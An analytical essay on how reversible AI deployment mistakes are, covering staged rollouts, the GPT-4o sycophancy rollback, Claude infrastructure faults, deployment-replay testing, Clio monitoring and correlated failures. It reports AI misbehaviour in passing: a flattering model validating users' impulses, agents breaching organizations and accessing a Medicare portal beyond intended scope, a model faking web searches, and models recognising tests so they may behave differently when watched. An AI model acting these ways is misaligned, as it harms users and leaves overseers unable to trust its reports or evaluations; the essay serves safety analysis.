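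Returning the recalled Airbus aircraft to earlier software was harder than it sounds. TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* reports that Airbus lacked full, up-to-date knowledge of which aircraft had which version. Its first alert listed no serial numbers, so airlines had to work out which of their aircraft it covered. At least one large airline ran short of the devices that load the software. Some older aircraft, at first estimated at 1,000, also needed a different computer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers avoids most of these problems because it knows which version each user is getting and can change it centrally.

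Everyone on the JetBlue flight noticed the failure immediately, but Airbus took 29 days to connect it to the update and act. If the 6,000 aircraft each flew four times a day, they made about 700,000 flights with the faulty software in that time. The harm that could not be undone was limited, partly by luck, to 22 minor injuries and a weekend of cancelled and delayed flights.

Because the software was easy to withdraw, Airbus could also act on weak evidence. Sources told TRT World that the link between the software and the incident was "possible but unproven" when Airbus issued the alert. Investigators can take years to settle such questions. According to SIDC, they took over three years to publish their final report on a violent pitch-down that injured more than 100 people on a Qantas A330 in 2008. If the only remedy in 2025 had been to ground 6,000 aircraft until engineers designed a new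 fix, Airbus and the regulators would have had a much stronger reason to wait for proof. EASA (2026) has since replaced the emergency order with one that gives airlines other ways to comply.

### How a staged rollout works

The update was already on most of the fleet when the A320 fault appeared. In a staged rollout, a developer releases a change to a small share of users first and expands the release if measurements stay good, so fewer people are exposed when a fault appears.

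Imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. As far as automatic checks can tell, the current model gives a harmful answer in 2 conversations out of every 10,000. The developer could release a new model like this:

1. It picks 1% of users at random and gives them the new model, which will then have about a million conversations a day. The other 99% keep the old model. If a big news story changes what people ask about, it will affect both groups, so the developer can still compare them.
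2. Before anyone uses the new model, the developer writes a stopping rule. A group this size would get about 200 harmful answers a day from the old model, and luck alone would push the count above 250 less than once in 3,000 days. The rule is therefore to withdraw the new model if the count passes 250.
3. It counts the harmful answers. If the new model's true rate is 3 in 10,000, there should be about 300 on the first day, and the chance that the rule catches the problem that day is over 99%.
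4. If the count stays below the limit, the developer widens the release to 10% of users, then to half, then to everyone, with a new limit for each stage.

In this example, the worse model would give about 100 extra harmful answers on its first day, compared with 10,000 if it were released to everyone at once. A staged release is also easier to reverse, because almost everyone is still using the old model.

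The developer should write the rule in advance because people who see a count of 270 after months of work on a model can usually find a reason to accept it. NASA's reviewers did something similar when they judged new O-ring damage against the damage they had last accepted.

Now suppose the new model also has a much rarer fault that leads to a disaster once in 10 million conversations. The fault has only about a 10% chance of appearing during a day at the 1% stage, but after the full release it will appear about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it before then, the developer would need about 30 million conversations, or 30 days at the 1% stage. Even if it did appear, one more case among 200 ordinary failures would not trigger the stopping rule. The developer needs a separate rule that stops the release after a single confirmed case of the worst kind of failure, and someone has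 to recognize that case.

Going straight to 10% of users would get the developer its 30 million conversations in three days. This would do no extra harm if people noticed each disaster at once, because the fault appears just as often per conversation. But if a disaster takes two weeks to come to light, the developer should expect one or two more in that time at 1% of users and 14 more at 10%. Small stages are most valuable for failures that people discover late, which a developer in a hurry is least likely to wait for.

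Airlines could not rely on this method to catch rare faults. One per cent of the A320 family is about 99 aircraft, and at four flights a day each, they would take three and a half years to make 500,000 flights.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT for almost a year. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the company's checks had missed the problem.

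OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved. In offline tests, staff ran the model on prepared questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also checked its personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Finally, expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI decided to release the new version because the users had responded well.

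The A/B test was much like the first stage of a rollout, and making it bigger would not have helped. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving the responses. Such a model gets more approval from its users, which is what OpenAI was measuring. Testing with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI even more confident that the update was good. To catch the fault, OpenAI would have needed to measure something that flattery does not improve, such as whether the model still corrects people who are wrong.

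Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the tests and user data over the expert testers, and OpenAI came to much the same view. The testers were right about this update, but we don't know how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose that 1 update in 10 is bad, and that testers have doubts about every bad update and half of the good ones. Then only 18% of the updates they doubt are bad. Their doubts would still be a very good reason to spend another week finding out what is bothering them, though a poor reason to cancel the release.

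OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then watched how people were using it, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started going back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

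OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. The larger problem was how many people had received it before Sunday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI gave all of them the new version before starting two days of close monitoring. If it had stopped at 5% of users for the weekend, up to 25 million people would have been exposed, though with fewer users to complain, OpenAI might have noticed the problem more slowly.

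Most of the changes that OpenAI announced afterwards were meant to catch faults earlier. It said it would:

- add sycophancy to the tests it runs before a release
- block a release over problems of behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user data look good
- let volunteers try some updates first
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". NASA learned something similar when it changed how it applied foam to the shuttle's tank.

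### What a rollback can't reach

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it ran the model on its own servers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. If a developer later finds a serious fault in such a model, it can take down its copy and publish a better version, but it can't make anyone switch and usually doesn't know who has the old one.

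Airbus did not control the 6,000 aircraft either, but regulators could forbid airlines to fly them. EASA's order also barred airlines from installing the faulty version on any other aircraft. Nobody has such authority over copies of a model on private computers, so a faulty version may never be fully withdrawn once its weights are published. Publishing the weights does prevent a developer from changing or removing a model that people depend on, and it lets outside researchers examine the model for faults. But most of the developer's chances to prevent harm come before publication. A developer can still stage the release by offering the model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights.

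A rollback also doesn't undo decisions that users have already made on a model's advice. OpenAI says that the GPT-4o update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By the time the company restored the old version, someone might have resigned from a job or sent a message that ended a friendship. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update had harmed, but if it led 1 weekly user in 100,000 to make a decision they regretted, that would be 5,000 people.

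This kind of harm also depends on what people use a model for. OpenAI wrote that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A tendency to flatter does little lasting damage when someone wants a poem about a cat, but it can do a great deal when someone is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. A developer's estimate of how reversible its mistakes are can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

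Besides withdrawing a model, a developer that keeps logs could search them for dangerous advice and warn the users who received it, as a carmaker writes to owners about a faulty brake. If the model gave the wrong dose of a medicine, a warning a day later might prevent most of the harm. It would be harder to say what a warning about flattery should contain, and many users would dislike having a company search their private conversations, even for a good reason.

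Rolling back an AI agent doesn't undo the harm it has already done on other people's computers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests that its staff had set up wrongly. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Stopping the model keeps it from making another package, and removing the package from wherever people download it prevents new installations, but neither step cleans the 15 systems. Their owners have to work out what the code did and repair any damage, and they can't start until someone tells them what happened.

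Another incident disclosed in 2026 involved an agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. An operator can end an agent's access in seconds, but if the agent has read someone's medical record, nobody can make that record private again. The people responsible for the portal would have to find out what the agent had opened and whether any of it had gone elsewhere.

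The visa applications that Anthropic's model sent to the State Department did little harm because the department had not processed any of them. Many organizations have delays like this, which give people time to catch a mistake. A bank that holds a large payment overnight can cancel it in the morning. Developers can build similar delays into agents, for example by requiring a person to approve each email before the agent sends it. If 2% of an agent's actions are hard to reverse, a person who checks only those will review 200 of every 10,000.

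Requiring approval for irreversible actions works only if the developer knows which actions are hard to reverse. In the security tests and the visa case, Anthropic's staff believed the agents were working on practice targets, where nothing they did would matter. An approval rule might not have stopped the agents, because the staff would have classified the actions as harmless. Cutting a test system off from the internet is safer, since it doesn't depend on anyone classifying each action correctly.

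### Does an easy way back make developers careless?

A developer that can withdraw a bad model in a day has less to lose from releasing one, so it may test less. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being bad, and an extra week of tests would catch every fault but cost the developer $10 million in delay. If the developer couldn't withdraw a bad model, releasing one would cost it $500 million. The tests would save it $25 million on average, so it would run them. If a quick rollback cut the cost of a bad release to $50 million, the tests would save only $2.5 million on average, and the developer would skip them.

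But suppose a bad model also does $300 million of harm to users before the developer withdraws it. Counting that harm, the tests would save $17.5 million on average, so skipping them is a mistake. The developer skips them anyway because the rollback protects the company much better than it protects the users.

There are hints of this attitude in OpenAI's second post-mortem, where the company wrote that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice, "but we'll keep moving quickly to fix issues and prevent harm." OpenAI did not say that being able to roll back had influenced its decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts, and one case could not establish that anyway. A company that has withdrawn several bad updates without much trouble might also start to see them as normal, a form of normalization of deviance.

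The shuttle is the best evidence against this worry. NASA had no way to undo a booster failure, so by the same logic it should have been extremely careful about the boosters. Instead, it concluded that they would not fail. The commission wrote that, in retrospect, the possibility of a booster failure had not been remote at all. When people have no way out of a danger and want to go ahead anyway, they have a strong motive to believe that the danger is small. An organization that can go back with little trouble is freer to admit that something is wrong, as Airbus did over a holiday weekend.

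Taking rollback away would therefore be a poor way to make developers careful. Airlines have both rollback and careful testing, since regulators require long analysis and testing before an aircraft carries passengers, even if engineers could easily reload its old software. An AI developer could decide how much to test a new version based on the harm that would remain after withdrawing it. If a new version of a chatbot might use too many exclamation marks, the developer can release it to 1% of users and check. If an agent will be able to move customers' money, being able to roll it back quickly doesn't justify shorter tests, because a rollback won't return the money.

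## One model that behaves differently for each user

When the JetBlue A320 pitched down, everyone on board felt it. If an airliner's controls fail, they fail for every passenger at once. Every shuttle flight also took place in full view of NASA's engineers and the public.

Two people using the same chatbot model at the same moment have separate conversations. One may get sound answers for a year while the other gets dangerous ones every week, and neither has any way of knowing about the other.

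### Where the differences come from

A language model bases its reply on all the text it receives. Someone who asks "Is it safe to take these two tablets together?" may get a different answer from someone who asks "Why do doctors fuss about taking these two tablets together?" The text also includes the earlier conversation, so an hour of complaints about doctors can affect the reply to either question. Some chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so the effect can last for months.

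Operators, the companies that build products on a developer's model, add a system prompt that users may never see. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 of these prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. They measured how likely each prompt made the model to choose the wrong answer to questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. An operator could by chance write a prompt that makes the model behave worse than it did in the developer's tests.

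Even identical text can produce different replies. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's software first narrows the choice to the most likely words, whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. If a question has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, about 99 out of 100 people who ask it will see nothing wrong.

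Two people who believe they are using the same model may be using different versions of it. Anthropic runs its model, Claude, on three kinds of chip and offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as its own. It also tries changes on small groups of users first, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

### When can conversations be pooled?

Statisticians call trials exchangeable if nothing known in advance makes any one of them more likely to fail than another. Formally, reordering a series of results doesn't change its probability. If one of three conversations is going to fail, the first, second and third are equally likely to be the one. We can pool exchangeable trials and use the overall failure rate for each.

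Whether trials are exchangeable depends on what we know. Someone who knew nothing about O-rings could have pooled Challenger's last launch with the 24 earlier shuttle flights, but the engineers at Morton Thiokol knew that the cold made this launch different. Exchangeable trials don't have to be independent, since copies of a model can share a fault that nobody knows about.

Suppose 200 of a million conversations are about stopping a certain epilepsy drug, and the model gives dangerous advice in 20 of those and in none of the others. The pooled failure rate is 1 in 50,000, but the rate is 1 in 10 for people asking about the drug and zero for everyone else. Although correct as an average, the pooled rate doesn't describe the risk to any of these users.

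A clean record can mislead in the same way. If the developer had seen no failures in the million conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the average failure rate at 3 per million. But only 200 of those conversations were about the drug, so the limit for them would be 1.5%, 5,000 times as high.

Airlines have this problem too, which is why IATA reports separate rates for turboprops and for different regions. But a passenger can see that an aircraft has propellers, and nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a conversation. Thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child or has mentioned a medicine, would divide conversations into more than a billion groups, so a billion conversations would average less than one per group.

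### What a random audit misses

Suppose a model fails badly in 1 conversation out of 100,000, and the developer has people read 10,000 conversations picked at random. The chance that none of them contains the failure is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

The auditors will therefore find nothing about 90% of the time. In a billion conversations, the failure will still occur about 10,000 times.

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, they would need to read about 300,000 conversations. At three minutes each, that would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A developer could have another model read them instead. If that model flagged every real failure and 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would flag about 3 real failures and 300 false alarms, which a person could check in two days.

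Auditors can find many more failures if they know which conversations to check. Suppose all the failures occur in Welsh conversations, which make up 1 in 1,000 of the total. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten Welsh conversations, and the model fails in only 1% of those, so the auditors would probably find no failures. If they read 10,000 Welsh conversations instead, they should find about 100. But they would need some reason to suspect that the failures were in Welsh.

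### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults, all in the systems that run the model rather than in the model itself.

| Fault | What happened | Share of requests | Began | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | From 4 September |
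| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or code contained obvious errors | No figure published | 25 August | 2 September |
| Word selection | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | No figure published | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected few requests but many people. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers on other platforms had much less trouble. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and it affected fewer than 1 in 250,000 requests on Google's.

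Users' experiences also differed because the routing was "sticky". After one request went to a wrong server, the user's next requests usually went there too. If each request were routed separately, a user who made 100 requests while 0.8% of traffic was misrouted would have a 55% chance of getting at least one degraded answer, but would probably get only one or two. If the requests came in five sessions of 20, and each session stayed on one server, the chance would fall to 4%, but an unlucky user would get 20 degraded answers in a row. That user would say Claude had become useless, even though most others would say it was fine.

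The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Some people accused Anthropic of making Claude worse to save money. Willison (2025) quotes the company denying this and blaming unrelated bugs.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the test results were noisy. As a rough illustration of the noise, suppose a model normally gets 10% of test questions wrong, and 20% on a faulty server. If 0.8% of requests went to the faulty server, the model would get about 1,008 questions wrong out of 10,000 instead of 1,000, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 30. If 16% went there, the count would be about 1,160, which should be obvious. But tests that ran on correctly configured servers could not detect the routing fault, however many requests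 were misrouted. Anthropic has since said it will test its live systems continuously.

The word-selection fault was harder to study because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, thinking they had solved the underlying problem. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not reported.

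Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the complaints began. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault first appeared, and took another two weeks to apply it everywhere. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on 12 September. Airbus took a similar time, 29 days, to trace the JetBlue incident to a software update and act, but it started from a single event that everyone on board had witnessed.

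### Predicting failures too rare to test

Testers usually send a model each query once and record whether the reply was bad. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a given query will produce a bad reply, which they call its elicitation probability. This is more informative because a query that produces a bad reply once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, yet it is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion.

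They then look at how the worst value grows as the number of queries increases. The tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village, and in the same way, the worst of 100,000 queries is usually worse than the worst of 1,000. To predict how much worse, they convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment. In an invented example, the first two rows are results from a test and the last two are predictions:

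| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The developer has not seen any bad replies, but can predict that somebody will eventually ask a question that produces one about once in 60 tries. The method also gives the risk for a whole deployment, which can be high even if every query looks fairly safe. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

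Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some predictions were far off. But the predictions were too low only about a third of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

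For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model's calculations. A real user could get the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, they drew hundreds of replies to each query and checked each reply for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

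The method assumes that people in deployment will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the questions differ. Attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and users try new things when a model gets better. Jones and colleagues also made predictions across at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to ChatGPT's 62 billion conversations a year would be a 62-million-fold increase.

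### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can test a new model on their past messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its researchers take a past ChatGPT conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

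OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports predictions of how often models would misbehave once released. Across the releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its predictions before looking at how often the released model misbehaved, although it had updated the method after the release. This is close to the record of forecasts a developer would need to judge how well it can predict a new model's behaviour.

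When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays usually predicted the direction correctly. On the kinds where the researchers could compare them with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, the replays were right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. But many rates hardly changed between releases. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked better than the replays for 9 of the 20 kinds, and the replays were no better overall.

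The worst prediction was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2.

The study also gives some evidence on how changes in users affect predictions. To separate the causes of error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own users and from an earlier model's users. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people wrote between these releases therefore mattered fairly little, which supports predicting from past queries. But the models all belonged to one series. If a new model could run a household's finances, old conversations would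 contain few examples of people asking it to.

Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single release than between successive releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt and other settings while the model was in use.

Replays may also be more accurate than ordinary tests because models often recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations in every set of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers are also a group it treats differently, and their results do not apply to everyone else.

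The replays of ChatGPT conversations left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so they would not show a fault that appears only when someone uploads a contract. OpenAI also doesn't expect to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

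Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but their predictions will be less accurate than those made with recent private data. Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. OpenAI suggests that chats people volunteered to share may not represent more sensitive uses, and that usage has changed a good deal since the chats were collected.

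### The nearest thing to a flight recorder

Anthropic's closest equivalent to airlines' flight-data monitoring is a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. It works in several steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
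4. The system discards groups that have too few users or conversations, and another check removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see the groups but not the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. In a test, the system sorted nearly 20,000 artificial conversations into categories with 94% accuracy.

Clio can reveal patterns that nobody would notice by reading one conversation at a time. For example, it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them.

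Clio is much less useful for rare failures, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose it samples 250,000 conversations and discards any group smaller than 50. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times, so even if Clio grouped those conversations together, it would discard the group. It would have to sample about 5 million conversations to find 50 examples. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Even then, the software has to recognise that a handful of conversations belong together.

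In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo in over half of the conversations it studied. But Anthropic says the results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

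A flight recorder measures an aircraft's speed, whereas Anthropic Insights produces a model's interpretation of what people said. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the tool's groups to measure how often something goes wrong. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting, but these require someone to know in advance what to count.

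The system also can't follow people after a conversation ends, and it may cover the most important uses poorly. The 2026 studies excluded customers on business plans and companies that build products on Claude. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that from November 2026 business customers could keep records of their conversations with Anthropic's most capable models on their own cloud services. Anthropic's software scans those records and alerts the company to possible attacks, but its staff can't read the conversations behind an alert.

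Customers have good reasons to want such limits, whereas an airline can share its aircraft's speeds with much less worry. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in future studies to better protect privacy, which will also hide more of the small groups. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute in *CLIOPATRA* that the existing protections are sufficient.

### Do users find faults sooner than testers?

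Having many different users also helps to expose faults. A team of 100 testers, each holding 30 conversations a day, would need 100 days to reach the 300,000 conversations that give a good chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure. ChatGPT's users hold that many in under three minutes. They also bring situations that no tester would invent, as airlines do when they fly an aircraft for years in damp, salty air.

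Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. At OpenAI, Sheahan had models search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT was to blame. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request was ambiguous. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user found out by running it. The code would have looked fine to a tester who read the request the same way as ChatGPT.

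But users can run into a fault long before anyone identifies it, as Claude's users did with the routing fault. Users are good at exposing failures they recognise and complain about, provided the developer can connect the complaints. They were much less help in exposing GPT-4o's flattery, which many seemed to like. Users are also harmed by the failures they find, as the owner of the spreadsheet was.

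A developer can get most of this benefit from a staged rollout. At the 1% stage, ChatGPT's users would hold 300,000 conversations with a new version in a little over four hours. A staged rollout works less well for failures that affect a very small group. Suppose 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users have a rare disease, and the model gives dangerous advice in 1 out of every 1,000 conversations about it. If each of them asks about it once a week, the full release will produce about one dangerous answer a week. The 1% stage would include only about 12 of them, and it would have to last more than a year and a half before a dangerous answer was likely to appear.

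## Failures that every copy shares

Users of the same AI model can have very different experiences, but they all depend on the same set of numbers. If training leaves a fault in those numbers, every copy has it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one defect or event makes many copies fail together.

Suppose 1,000 companies each use a copy of the same agent to pay their bills, and each copy fails on 1 day in 1,000. If the copies fail independently, about one company a day has trouble, and the developer's staff can help it. If they fail only when something affects all of them, the average failure rate is the same, but nothing goes wrong on most days, and about once in 1,000 days all 1,000 companies stop paying their bills at once.

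After a year, the first developer would have seen about 365 failures, while the second would have a 69% chance of having seen none. If so, the second could point to 365,000 days of use without a failure and, by the rule of three, put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 122,000, even though the true rate is 1 in 1,000. But it would have observed only 365 separate days, which give a limit of about 1 in 122.

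### How many trials is a million conversations worth?

Most sets of trials are partly correlated, somewhere between completely independent and all failing together. Pollsters face this problem when they interview several members of one household, who tend to have similar opinions. They use a formula, usually credited to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to calculate the effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that would give as much information as the correlated ones.

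The formula uses the correlation between the outcomes of two trials, ρ. It is 0 if trials are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary if we repeated the whole set of trials:

1. Score each of n trials as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and call the variance of each score σ².
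2. The variance of the sum includes the n separate variances and a term ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of trials. It is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².
3. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.
4. The average of m independent trials has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a million conversations and ρ = 0.001, the effective number of independent trials is 999. With ten million it is 999.9, so the extra nine million conversations add less than one independent trial. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1,000.

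The value 0.001 is only an illustration, but it is a large correlation for rare failures. If one conversation in a million fails on average, a correlation of 0.001 means that after one conversation has failed, the chance that another fails is about 1 in 1,000. This could happen if 1 release in 1,000 had a fault that made 1 conversation in 1,000 fail and all the other releases were sound.

In that example, a million clean conversations would be excellent evidence that the release that produced them didn't have the fault, because the fault would have ruined about 1,000 of them. They would be much weaker evidence about the failure rate across all releases, because they sampled only one. The effective sample size therefore depends on whether the developer wants to predict failures in that release or across releases.

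### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. One faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

The FAA issued an order on 7 November telling crews how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency finished a risk assessment on 3 December. According to Roll Call (2019), the assessment predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the flaw. The public did not learn of this until a House committee released the document a year later, as FlightGlobal reported. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

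The FAA's assessment used an average lifetime of 45 years, according to International Business Times, so 15 crashes would mean one every three years. Even if all 4,800 aircraft had already been flying, the chance of a crash in the 132 days between the two accidents would have been about 11%. The real fleet was less than a tenth of that size, so the chance was about 1%. The FAA probably underestimated the risk, though it may have been very unlucky. A review that Congress ordered from the National Academy of Sciences later found gaps in the FAA's method, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

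Aviation still had a great advantage because the fault looked the same both times, so two crashes were enough to suggest a shared cause. In both, the pilots fought software that kept pushing the nose down. When the FAA grounded the MAX, it cited wreckage and satellite tracking that showed similarities between the two flights.

A shared fault in an AI model can look different to each user. A model that has become sycophantic, as GPT-4o did, might encourage one user to stop taking a medicine, another to lend money to a swindler, and a third to cut off contact with a brother. A doctor, a bank and a family would each see one of these events and could explain it without mentioning the model. Even if all three users complained to the developer, its staff might file the complaints separately under health, fraud and relationships.

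### When every copy changes at once

Every 737 MAX left the factory with the flaw, but sensors failed on one aircraft at a time. The Lion Air crash was therefore a warning about the rest of the fleet, although the FAA's response was too weak. If every copy of an AI model fails at the same moment, there is no earlier failure to learn from.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike had sent this kind of update to all its customers at once, and afterwards it promised to release such updates in stages.

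A developer can release its own changes to a model gradually, but it can't control how quickly outside events affect every copy. If someone publishes a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, the trick works on every copy the same day. A million people may ask about the same drug recall within an hour, and if the model misinterprets the recall, most of them will get the same bad advice.

The CrowdStrike failure was obvious because the computers stopped working. If an update made a model's advice slightly worse for everyone, all the copies would keep running and nobody would see a sudden change.

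### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Companies could try to protect themselves by using several models from different developers. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

Researchers borrowed the word monoculture from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field if all farmers grow the same variety. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the idea to hiring. They proved that firms can make worse decisions overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even one more accurate than each firm's own judgment. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2022 that systems built from shared components would tend to fail the same people.

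Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested these ideas using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

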